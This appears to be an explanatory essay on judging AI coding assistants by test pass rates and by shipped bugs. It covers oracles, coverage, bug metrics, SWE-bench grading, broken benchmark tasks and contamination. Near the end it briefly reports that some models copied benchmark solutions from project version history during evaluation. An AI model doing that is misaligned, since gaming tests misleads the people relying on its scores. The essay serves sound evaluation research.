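# Evaluating AI Coding Assistants by the Bugs They Ship and the Tests They Pass

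## What test results and shipped bugs each tell you

An AI coding assistant uses a language model to write or change code. Some assistants complete the line a programmer is typing, while others, usually called agents, carry out a whole task from a written request. Two obvious ways to judge the resulting code are to count how often it passes tests and how many bugs it causes once people are using it. An assistant can do well on one count and badly on the other because the counts come from different stages of the code's development and use.

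### One change, from draft to bug report

Suppose an online shop wants orders totaling 50 or more to ship free, and a developer asks an assistant to add the rule to the checkout. The assistant writes a condition that makes shipping free if the total is greater than 50 and charges the usual fee otherwise. This code is correct for every total except exactly 50, where it charges for shipping that should be free.

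While the code is still a draft, the assistant may run it, hit an error and rewrite it, and the project's saved history normally won't show this. *Between the Commits* (2026) counted such corrections in the session transcripts of a codebase written entirely by AI. Of the times the model generated code, four (3.8%) involved an error in the code itself and eight (7.6%) an error in the tests. These numbers are small and come from one project, but neither test results on the finished code nor bug reports will include these mistakes.

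The draft then becomes a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that others review before it is merged into the project. Opening one usually triggers continuous integration (CI), in which a server automatically builds the program, runs the project's tests and often checks formatting. Suppose the shop's tests try an order of 20, which should be charged for shipping, and an order of 80, which should not. Both tests pass. Test results come from this stage, before anyone merges the code. The usual summary is the pass rate, the share of tasks on which the submitted code passes every test used for grading. On a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing assistants, evaluation ends at this stage.

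A colleague at the shop reads the change, sees nothing wrong and merges it, and the shop releases the new version. Some time later, a customer whose basket comes to exactly 50 has to pay for shipping and complains. Someone recognises the complaint as a bug, finds the faulty condition and writes a fix. The change now has a known shipped bug, which is a fault in merged or released code that tests and review did not catch. An evaluator can count it from the complaint, from the fix, or from a revert if the shop undoes the change instead. If the customer had paid without complaining, the same faulty code would have counted as clean.

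### What a test checks

A test has an input, an expected result, and a check that compares it with what the program did. For the order of 80, the expected result is a shipping fee of zero. A "test oracle" is whatever determines whether the output is right, and in most tests it is just the expected value somebody wrote down.

The hard part of writing a test is knowing the correct output. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates this with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns "false". To confirm that this is correct, a tester needs to know the calendar rule that years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. For most real programs, nobody has the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort. This difficulty is known as the oracle problem.

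One way round it is to run the existing program and take its output as the expected result. These tests catch later changes in behaviour, but Mughal and Bilal point out that they let through any bug that is already there. Fan, Gokkaya and colleagues (2023) had warned in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* that the practice risks "baking in" whatever the current version gets wrong. At the shop, somebody could run the new code on an order of 50, see a shipping fee and record it as the expected result. The shop would then have three passing tests and the same bug, which is why tests that an assistant derives from its own code need particular care.

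### Why a finite set of tests cannot prove the code right

The shop forgot a test, but every test suite leaves something out. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra asked how anyone could know that a computer's circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers worked. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, or about 18 quadrillion. At some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. So a tester can only try a sample, which can reveal bugs but, as Dijkstra concluded, can never prove that none are left.

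This gets worse as programs grow. Dijkstra estimated that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly p^N. A team that is 99% sure of each of 100 components should be only about 37% sure of the program.

How much a sample misses depends on how the tester picks it. Suppose one order in 500 comes to exactly 50. A tester who replays 100 randomly chosen orders, with the right expected fee for each, will miss the bug with probability (499/500)^100, or about 82%. A shop with a thousand orders a day would overcharge two customers daily. Good testers therefore test where mistakes are likely. One standard technique is to test on both sides of every limit, because developers often put limits slightly in the wrong place. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the study text for a widely used testing certificate, explains this technique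 in detail. If the shop's orders come in whole amounts, the tester would try 49 and 50, and the test at 50 would expose the bug.

Even this method can miss faults, because each test rules out only some of them. If the assistant had written "equal to 50" by mistake, the tests at 49 and 50 would both pass, and only the test with an order of 80 would fail.

Teams often judge how thorough their tests are by coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. Statement coverage counts the instructions that run, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision. The shop's two tests reach 100% on both because the order of 20 and the order of 80 take different branches at the condition.

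Coverage shows that tests ran the code, but not that they would fail if the code were wrong. *Covered Is Not Checked* (Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain, 2026) measured this gap in eleven open-source Java projects. Its tool takes each branch outcome that the tests reach, forces the decision to go the opposite way, and reruns the tests. For 18% of the covered outcomes, no test failed. Some of these don't indicate bad testing, because in about a third of a sample of 22, reversing the decision made no difference to the program's results. Tests can also pass this stricter check and still miss a bug. Forcing the shop's condition the wrong way makes both of its tests fail, so both outcomes would count as properly checked even though the bug at 50 is still there.

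Researchers have long doubted that coverage predicts how many faults a set of tests will find. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) found that larger test suites tend to have higher coverage and catch more faults, but much of the apparent link between coverage and faults caught disappears once the number of tests is held fixed. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) studied over 100,000 tests written by 11 language models in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, and their results were more mixed. Coverage was useful for comparing models when the code under test was sound and the tests were meant to catch later mistakes. It was unreliable when the code might already contain the bug, as is the case when evaluating newly written code.

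The most important comparison here is between test coverage and bugs found after release. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Kochhar and colleagues, which found no significant correlation between the two across 100 open-source Java projects. I would not rely too heavily on this result.

 Projects differ in how many users they have to report bugs, and that alone could hide a real effect.

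### What each measure offers

Despite these limits, tests are convenient. They run in minutes, cost little, and normally give the same result when rerun on the same code. An evaluator can run identical tests on two assistants' work and see exactly which input caused a failure.

Shipped bugs are less convenient to measure than test results, but they are what users suffer, and test results matter largely because they help predict them. ISTQB distinguishes between the error a person makes, the defect it leaves in the code, and the failure that may follow when the code runs. Some defects cause a failure only in particular circumstances, and some never do. A count of shipped bugs usually starts from failures that somebody noticed, so it misses an unknown number of defects.

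Evidence from shipped bugs also arrives late. A 2017 study by Li and Paxson, cited in *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023), put the typical lifespan of a security bug at 438 days, and that of other bugs higher. *Latent Mutants* (2025) cites lifespans of 90 days to 11 years for real faults. Those figures mostly describe code written by people, but bugs can also go unfixed for a long time in AI-written code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes an undefined variable, a very simple mistake, that went unfixed for 42 days. Of the 464,900 issues that the study tracked from AI-written changes, 22.7% were still in the code, though that total includes "code smells", which is code that works but is hard to maintain.

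A bug can remain unfixed long after someone notices the failure. For bugs in operating system kernels, *SoK* (2026) found a median of 35 days between the first observed crash and the fix, and 13% took over a year. These figures leave out bugs that nobody has fixed yet. An evaluator who stops counting fixes after a month will mainly count the quick ones.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 failures in one personal-assistant system that had 4,286 unit tests. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days while the automatic indicators stayed green. In one case, a function looked for a file in three places, but the release process had put it in a fourth. The tests passed because the test folders were set up with the same wrong assumption. People discovered about 70% of the failures by noticing something wrong in the system's output. Wu collected only failures that had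 slipped past the checks, so the cases don't show how many bugs the tests stopped. They also leave out failures that nobody has noticed yet.

Evaluators also have to connect each bug to the change that caused it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tried a rough version of this inside one company by checking whether the author of a merged pull request opened a bug-fix pull request in the same repository within seven days. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled pull requests. But the same authors also opened new-feature pull requests 4.8 points more often, so they may have been busier rather than writing buggier code. Without records of which files each change touched, the study could link fixes to earlier changes only loosely.

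### Merged code has already been through the tests

Comparing the test results of merged changes with the bugs they caused mostly fails to show whether passing tests means fewer bugs. The reason has little to do with how good the tests are.

Suppose an assistant submits 100 changes, of which 70 are correct and 30 are faulty. The project's tests pass all 70 correct changes and 10 of the faulty ones. Before merging, the results are highly informative, because every change that failed is faulty and seven in eight of those that passed are correct. The team then merges the 80 changes that passed. Ten of them will cause bugs, but the test results cannot show which ten, because all 80 passed. Because of this selection effect, a researcher who studied only the merged changes would find no link between passing and quality, even though the tests had kept out two thirds of the faulty changes.

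Real projects filter less strictly than that. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, examined 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents, of which 71.48% were merged. Most merged ones had few or no failed checks, and each additional failed check went with about 15% lower odds of merging. The filter is real, then, but leaky. Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, compared merged agent pull requests from a project's core developers with those from its more occasional contributors:

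| Checks on merged agent pull requests | Core developers | Occasional contributors |
|---|---|---|
| All succeeded | 51.2% | 43.1% |
| Failed | 16.5% | 20.0% |
| None ran | 11.2% | 19.1% |

We cannot assume that every merged change passed its project's tests, although the published shares do not add up to 100% and a "failure" here can be a formatting complaint as easily as a broken test. Changes merged despite a failed check are a poor group to compare with the others, because the maintainers may have looked into the failures and decided they were harmless.

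Other information available at the time of the merge also does little to predict problems. In *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), 4.5% of merged agent pull requests received a verified fix within 30 days, and the signals available at the merge differed only slightly between these and the rest. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) likewise found that faster merging and higher acceptance did not consistently go with better code afterwards. The code itself is somewhat more informative. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a model that uses the content of changes to predict which ones developers will modify after the merge. Given one change that developers later modified and one that they left alone, it ranks the modified one higher about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Developers modify code for many reasons besides bugs, so this figure does not measure how well anyone can spot a faulty change before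 it ships.

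## Choosing what to count and what to compare it with

Two evaluators can study the same project over the same six months and disagree about whether an AI coding assistant made the code buggier, without either making a mistake. One may count customer complaints and the other fixes, or one may divide the count by lines of code and the other by merged changes. It is better to make these choices before seeing the data, because evaluators who make them afterwards can easily favor the ones that give the answer they expected.

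### What counts as a bug

The online shop's shipping bug would show up as a user report and later as a fix, but few teams would call it an incident, which usually means a failure bad enough that someone has to restore service. Static analysis, in which a tool searches code for suspicious patterns without running it, would probably miss the bug too, because "greater than 50" is ordinary code.

The number of user reports depends on how many people use the product. Later bug fixes are easy to find in a project's history, but counting them misses bugs that nobody fixed. Incidents matter most to the business but are often too rare to show a difference between two assistants within a few months.

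Some reported bugs don't come from program code. *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026), a study of one large software company, prints four example records from the company's bug tracker, and only one is a coding error. The other three are a row missing from a database, a wrong value in a configuration file, and a database server installed without its search component. The wrong configuration value belongs in the count if the assistant writes configuration files as well as code, but the faulty server installation probably doesn't.

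The company's figures also include bugs that testers caught before release. That makes sense for a study of developers' mistakes, but it would overstate the number of shipped bugs.

### What to divide by

A team can report its total number of bugs, or it can report bugs per thousand lines of code written or changed, per merged change, or per delivered feature. A delivered feature is something new that users can do.

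An invented example shows how far these can diverge. Before adopting an assistant, a team delivers 20 features and merges 100 changes of 50 lines each, which cause 10 bugs. In an equally long period afterwards, it delivers 30 features and merges 160 changes of 80 lines each, which cause 20 bugs.

| Measure | Before | After | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs per thousand lines | 2.0 | 1.56 | How closely to check a given amount of code |
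| Bugs per 100 merged changes | 10 | 12.5 | How much review to give each change |
| Bugs per delivered feature | 0.50 | 0.67 | Whether the new features are worth the extra bugs |
| Total bugs | 10 | 20 | How many people to put on support and repairs |

Bugs per line fell by 22%, but changes became 1.6 times as long and the team merged 1.6 times as many of them. The support desk therefore has about twice as many bugs to deal with (0.78 × 1.6 × 1.6 ≈ 2), even though the assistant's vendor could truthfully advertise the 22% fall.

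Bugs per thousand lines is the riskiest of these measures to use alone, because an assistant can improve it by writing more code than it needs. If the same 160 changes had been twice as long and caused the same 20 bugs, the figure would have halved to 0.78. Bugs per feature is closer to what a team wants to know when deciding whether to keep the assistant, but features vary in size, from a new button to a new payment system.

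Something similar to the invented example happened at the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. At the company's April 2026 level of AI use, the study estimated that each developer opened 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts. Reverts therefore fell as a share of pull requests even though developers were undoing more changes, and a manager who saw only the share would think that less was going wrong.

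Even a "line" needs a definition. An evaluator might count only the lines a change adds, or also those it deletes, and might leave out comments and automatically generated files. *Learning from Past Mistakes* rejected bugs per thousand lines because much of the company's work was modifying or removing code, where a change of a few lines can take great effort and a long mechanical edit can take very little.

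The study used bugs per task and bugs per hour worked instead. After developers began getting regular feedback on their past bugs, the averages fell from 0.42 to 0.34 per task and from 0.048 to 0.040 per hour. Similar proportional drops in both measures are more convincing than a drop in only one. Bugs per hour is a poor measure for judging an AI assistant, though, because if the assistant halves the time a task takes and the number of bugs per task stays the same, bugs per hour will double.

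### Change failure rate

Many companies already track change failure rate, which DORA now calls "change fail rate". The usual definition comes from DORA, a Google research programme on how teams deliver software. Harvey, in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, defines it as the share of deployments (occasions when a team puts new code into use) that require immediate intervention, which probably means undoing the change or rushing out a fix. A deployment that causes several incidents counts only once. In an example from Apache DevLake's *DORA* documentation, two of five deployments cause one or more incidents, so the rate is 40%.

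The shop's shipping bug would probably not count, because nobody would treat it as an emergency. It might instead raise the deployment rework rate, the share of deployments that are unplanned work to fix bugs. DORA added this metric in 2024, according to *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026). If the shop waited to fix the bug until its next regular release, neither rate would change.

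DORA's definition of a failed change varies. *Survey Questions* defines it as a change that degrades the service and then needs a remedy, with no mention of urgency. An evaluator who takes the failure rate from a dashboard should check which definition the dashboard uses.

The rate also depends on how many changes go into each deployment. In the invented example, suppose that the 20 bugs came from 20 different changes and that each needed an urgent fix. If the team deploys every change separately, its change failure rate is 12.5%. If it deploys 16 randomly chosen changes at a time, the chance that a deployment contains at least one bad change is 1 − 0.875^16, or about 88%, even though the code is equally buggy. Change failure rate helps a team decide whether its releases are safe enough to continue at their current pace, but it is a bad way to compare assistants unless the teams release in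 the same way.

### What static analysis can and cannot stand in for

Static analysis appeals to evaluators because it gives them numbers on the day of the merge, so they don't have to wait for users to report problems. *Beyond Bug Fixes*, published in January 2026, used it on 1,210 merged pull requests in which AI agents fixed bugs in Python projects. The researchers ran a tool called SonarQube on each project before and after the merge and counted the new findings.

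Some agents looked much worse than others by raw counts, mostly because their pull requests were larger. Copilot's 106 pull requests added 235 findings, Devin's 100 added 99, and Cursor's 40 added 331. When the researchers divided each pull request's findings by the number of lines it added or deleted, most of the agents had similar medians, and a statistical test found no significant difference between them. Cursor's median remained somewhat higher.

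That conclusion is plausible, but the samples were very uneven, with 949 pull requests from Codex and only 15 from Claude Code, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. A few pull requests also dominated the totals, including one that accounted for 233 of Cursor's 331 findings. For every agent except Claude Code, about three quarters or more of the pull requests had no new findings, so the median over all of them would be zero. The comparison by size therefore seems to cover only pull requests with at least one finding, which leaves out how often each agent produced a pull request with none.

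Program length matters in other data too. Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, analysed 65,663 short Python programs from 73 language models. To adjust for length, they divided each model's total findings by its total lines of code and multiplied by 100. For OpenAI's o3, the checking tool Pylint reported an average of 6.4 findings per program on easy tasks and 9.6 on hard ones, but the programs for hard tasks were three times as long, so findings per 100 lines fell from about 52 to 26.

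Even after dividing by length, the count can include many findings that aren't bugs. Of the 1,190 new findings in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, SonarQube classed only 48 (4%) as bugs. Most of the rest were code smells. The most common finding was text repeated in several places in the code, which can annoy the next developer without affecting users.

Many warnings about serious errors are false alarms. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 433 warnings from the Chinese technology company Tencent, all about three kinds of serious error, such as dividing by zero. Developers and then separate reviewers had checked each warning by hand, and 328 (76%) were false. The rate will differ with other tools and code, but an evaluator who counted all 433 warnings as bugs would have counted about four times as many as were real.

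There is also some evidence that findings are poor predictors of where bugs will appear. *Some SonarQube Issues have a Significant but Small Effect on Faults and Changes* (2019) compared classes (units of code) with and without SonarQube findings in 33 open-source Java projects. The difference in later bug fixes was negligible, even for findings that SonarQube labelled as bugs. This result is weaker than it sounds because almost no class needed a fix in any given six months, and the study's measure of difference stays close to zero when nearly all the values are zero. If 3% of the classes with findings and 1% of those without had needed a fix, the measure would have been about 0.02, which the study would also have called negligible.

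The result of a comparison can depend on which findings are counted. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), human-written Python code had 429,247 findings, more than ChatGPT's code. Without one common kind of finding, the human total dropped to about 227,000, roughly level with ChatGPT's. Counting findings can also make an assistant look better even when its code passes fewer tests. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) reported 2.11 findings per passing task for the model that passed the most tests (77%) and 1.45 for the one that passed the fewest (60%).

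Static analysis still helps reviewers decide what to look at before merging. An evaluation can report static analysis findings too, as long as it keeps them out of the count of shipped bugs.

### How to weigh severity

A bug that loses customers' orders should not count the same as a misaligned button. It is clearer to report severe and minor bugs separately than to combine them in a weighted score, because the result can depend heavily on the weights. Suppose a team had 10 bugs before it adopted the assistant and 20 after, with one severe bug in each period. The unweighted count doubles. If a severe bug counts as 10 minor ones, the score rises from 19 to 29, or 53%. If it counts as 100, the score rises from 109 to 119, or 9%. Separate counts would show that only minor bugs increased.

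Severity labels in a bug tracker may not be reliable enough for evaluating coding assistants. *An Investigation into Inconsistency of Software Vulnerability Severity across Data Sources* (2021) examined security bugs in Bugzilla, the tracker used by Mozilla. The original reporters had set more than 97% of the severity ratings, and these generally disagreed with the ratings of Mozilla's security team. More experienced reporters were more likely to get the severity wrong. An evaluator can reduce the problem by writing a severity scale based on consequences, such as lost data or a wrong charge, and having someone apply it without knowing whether an AI wrote the code.

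Severity labels from static-analysis tools don't solve the problem. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, SonarQube assigned 574 bug and code-smell findings to its two highest severity levels, and 533 of those were code smells.

A company that knows what failures cost can use money instead of points. DORA's *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) gives an illustrative case of a team that goes from 50 deployments a year with a 5% failure rate to 56 with a 6% rate. Each failure lasts four hours and costs $100,000 an hour. The failure rate rises by a fifth, but the annual cost rises by about a third, from $1 million to $1.344 million, because the team also deploys more often.

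### Which period and which comparison

An evaluation needs a period for collecting changes and a fixed time to watch each one for bugs. It should also assign each bug to the period when someone wrote the faulty code. If a developer made a mistake in May, the team adopted an assistant in June and a customer complained in July, dating the bug by the complaint would wrongly attribute it to the assistant. *Learning from Past Mistakes* dated each bug by the original code. It compared three-month periods because a single month contained too little work per developer for a stable figure.

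The right comparison depends on the decision. A company choosing between two assistants needs to compare them on similar work, but this won't show whether it would be better off with neither. To find that out, it needs to know how the same team does without an assistant. Comparing people who use an assistant with colleagues who don't can mislead, because the two groups may already differ. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* compared each developer with their own earlier months because early adopters were already opening far more pull requests than other developers before they had the tools. Other things also change over those months, and randomly assigning who gets an assistant is the surest way to separate their effects from the assistant's.

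Human changes in the same project are a convenient comparison because the codebase and its maintainers are the same. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted commits (saved changes) by the agent Claude Code 32% less often than human commits in the same projects. The agent's code may have been better, or people may have given it safer work. Commits can also differ in size. Those by another agent, OpenHands, added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for human commits.

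Comparing AI-authored pull requests with human-written ones is also becoming harder. By the end of the period studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The remaining 10% may be unusual work, and some may include AI-written code that nobody labelled.

### What to put in writing first

Before anyone collects data, the evaluation plan should state:

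- the decision to be made, the main measure for it, and a second measure that would reveal if the first had improved for a bad reason, such as longer code
- which records count as bugs, and what to do with duplicates, configuration mistakes and outages that no change caused
- the unit to divide by, including which lines count if the unit is lines
- the severity scale, with an example of each level, and who will apply it
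- the dates between which changes enter the evaluation, and how long to watch each one
- the comparison group, and how to tell which changes the assistant wrote
- how large a difference would change the decision

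## Scoring an assistant with tests it did not write

Once the plan is written, the quickest thing to measure is the pass rate. The tests should be held out, meaning that the assistant neither wrote nor saw them. Writing good tests for hundreds of tasks is slow and expensive, so the builders of most public benchmarks reuse existing ones. They take a change that a project's developers have already made, hide the tests those developers wrote for it, and ask the assistant to make the change again.

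### How SWE-bench grades a patch

The model for most of these benchmarks is SWE-bench, released in 2023. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code and discuss issues (bug reports and requests for changes). OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the grading, which works like this:

1. The benchmark's builders find an issue that a project resolved with a pull request containing both a fix and tests.
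2. They restore the code to its state just before the fix.
3. The assistant receives that code and the text of the issue, but not the pull request or its tests.
4. The assistant edits the code and submits the edits as a patch.
5. A grading program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. "Fail-to-pass" tests failed on the old code and passed after the developers' fix, so they check whether the patch resolves the issue. "Pass-to-pass" tests passed both before and after the fix, so they check whether the patch has broken anything else.
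6. The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes.

Suppose the online shop's developers had added free shipping themselves and tested it with orders of 20 and 80. Before the change, customers paid for shipping on every order, so the test at 80 failed and the test at 20 passed. That would make the first test fail-to-pass and the second pass-to-pass. An assistant that wrote "greater than 50" would pass both and get full credit for the faulty rule.

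The developers' own fix is called the reference patch. Builders need it to sort the tests into the two groups, but the grading program doesn't compare the assistant's patch with it, so in principle any patch that solves the problem can pass. The program also doesn't check whether the code is readable or suits the project, but the evaluation group METR and Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) have both drawn on maintainers' judgement of what they would merge.

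Many tasks in the original SWE-bench were flawed. OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to check 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, with three people on each, and discarded a task if any of the three saw a serious problem. The reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might fail a valid solution and 38.3% for a vague description. In one task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the issue described a function that ignored one of its settings. To pass, a patch had to print a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had chosen in a pull request discussion the assistant couldn't see.

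OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks in this way and chose 500 of the rest to form SWE-bench Verified. For a year and a half, this was the standard coding benchmark in announcements of new models. *SWE-Bench Pro*, a later and harder benchmark, has 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, from 41 repositories.

### Repeated runs and error bars

An assistant can resolve a task on one run and fail it on the next, because a language model's output is partly random. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks from the company Datacurve, each assistant attempts the full set four times. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, reports pass@1, the share of all attempts that pass. Leaderboards sometimes also give pass@4, the share of tasks that at least one of four attempts resolves. An assistant with a 50% chance on every task would score about 50% on pass@1 and about 94% on pass@4. Pass@1 is the more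 relevant figure for a team that intends to run the assistant once and merge the result.

The choice of tasks matters too. Another 500 issues from the same projects would give a somewhat different pass rate, and a confidence interval shows how different it might plausibly be. For a pass rate p on n tasks, with one run each, the Wilson interval is a good choice because it still works when p is close to 0% or 100%:

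[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, this gives a 95% interval. An assistant that resolves 400 of 500 tasks has a pass rate of 80% and an interval from 76% to 83%. One that resolves 90 of 113 has nearly the same pass rate, but its interval runs from 71% to 86%. Many gaps between neighbours on a leaderboard are smaller than the width of that interval.

Repeated runs on the same tasks narrow the interval less than the same number of runs on new tasks would. Suppose an assistant attempts 100 tasks four times each and always resolves the same 60. We learn no more from the 400 attempts about how it would do on new tasks than we did from the first 100, but putting n = 400 into the formula would roughly halve the width of the interval.

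Resampling whole tasks is safer. A short program draws 100 tasks at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, keeps all four attempts for each task it draws, and calculates the pass rate. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, resampled by task for 2,186 patches from only 108 tasks. They found that 61% of the patches passed a revised set of tests, with an interval from 52% to 69%. Treating the patches as independent would have given an interval of about 59% to 63%, which is far too narrow.

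These intervals cover only the random variation from sampling tasks and runs. If the tests themselves are wrong, adding more tasks and runs will narrow the intervals without correcting the error.

### Correct patches that fail

A wrongly rejected patch is a correct patch that fails the tests. Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks.

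This figure is a share of the 138 hard tasks, so it comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of all 500, though people often repeat it as if it described the whole benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. The tests for those tasks can be passed, since o3 regularly passed them, but they may still reject some correct patches that differ from o3's.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they enforced one way of writing the fix. One such task came from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue was a request for pylint's diagrams to show the types that programmers had written in their code. The developers' fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports that function by name, but the name does not appear in the issue. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error before any test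 runs.

In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked things the description left out. One task came from a pull request that fixed three separate issues with one function in sympy, a mathematics library. The task describes only one of the issues, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described issue and failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

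OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. On Pro's public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which found that Pro had many of the same problems. An automatic filter picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and two separate reviews then examined those 286:

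| Review of the 286 suspicious tasks | Judged broken | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents investigated, and a researcher made the final decision | 200 | 27.4% |
| Five software engineers examined each task | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The true figure could be higher, because neither review looked at the 445 tasks that the filter had let through. This figure is not the share of correct patches that Pro rejects, because a broken task may still accept many correct patches, and some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

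Occasionally, a test's expected answer is wrong. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task from the project Flipt in which the operator "is not one of" behaved exactly like "is one of". Flipt's developers later corrected this, but the benchmark contains the earlier tests. Those tests require the operator to return "false" when checking whether 3 is absent from a list that does not contain it, so an assistant that implements the operator correctly will fail.

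When a patch fails a test, either the patch or the test may be at fault, and evaluators tend to blame the patch. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) found 28 faults in the graders of its own benchmark, 24 of which caused correct work to be rejected. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model. They recommend investigating the benchmark whenever several separately written solutions agree with each other and disagree with the expected answer. Such agreement is easy to check for, but solutions from one model can also agree because they share a mistake.

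Aggarwal and Hu looked for overly strict tests more systematically. They gave two language models each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both models predicted that some reasonable, correct fix would fail the tests. On tasks that people had already judged, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those thought to be fine. Across the full benchmarks, it flagged 23% of Verified and 35% of Pro. The top 30 entries on the Verified leaderboard resolved, on average, 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

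The flagged tasks might just be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu tested the flags by running code. They had a language model loosen the requirements that the descriptions had left open, then ran 2,186 failed patches from the top 30 entries against the new tests. The 61% figure comes from this run. If all of those patches were correct, each entry would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or 7 to 12 percentage points.

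That is an upper limit, because looser tests also let wrong patches through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed now passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had rightly checked. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, so the confirmation is less independent than it looks.

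### Answers the assistant has already seen

Benchmark contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the tasks or their solutions. It is hard to avoid with SWE-bench because the issues, fixes and tests are on public websites that AI companies use for training.

OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that the company had classed as almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a new parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, and this knowledge of the real project let it pass an unfair test.

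To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each Verified task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited a task's description and fix when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 could see the reference patches and might have revealed answers in its questions, so a second model checked the worst cases for such leaks. The examples leave little doubt that the models had seen some of the tasks, but they don't show how many points this added to any model's score.

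Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that tried to measure the effect of memorisation on older benchmarks of short programming exercises. Models did better on exercises that closely resembled their training data, and their performance on these differed from their performance on unfamiliar exercises by 32% to 62.5%. Familiar exercises may also be easier, so memorisation probably doesn't account for the whole gap. Ganhotra also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged signs of memorisation in footnotes to their SWE-bench-style scores when they launched GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, respectively.

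An assistant can also find the answer during the evaluation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' version history. An evaluator can prevent this by cutting off internet access and deleting everything in the repository that dates from after the task's starting point.

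Contamination from training is harder to undo, so evaluators usually use tasks that no model can have seen. Datacurve wrote the DeepSWE tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the public projects. A company can more easily build tasks from its own private pull requests, ideally ones merged after the assistant's training data ends. The tests in those pull requests were also written for one particular fix, so someone still needs to check whether they require names or messages that the task description doesn't mention.

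### Wrong patches that pass

A wrongly accepted patch is an incorrect patch that passes the tests. Researchers usually look for such patches by writing more tests and running them on patches that have already passed.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the extra tests. They ran each test on the program with the reference patch and again with the assistant's patch, then investigated any difference in the results. One task, from the plotting library seaborn, requires a curve-fitting function that handles missing data. The original test removes a value from both x and y. A patch that passed this test crashed when only x had a missing value.

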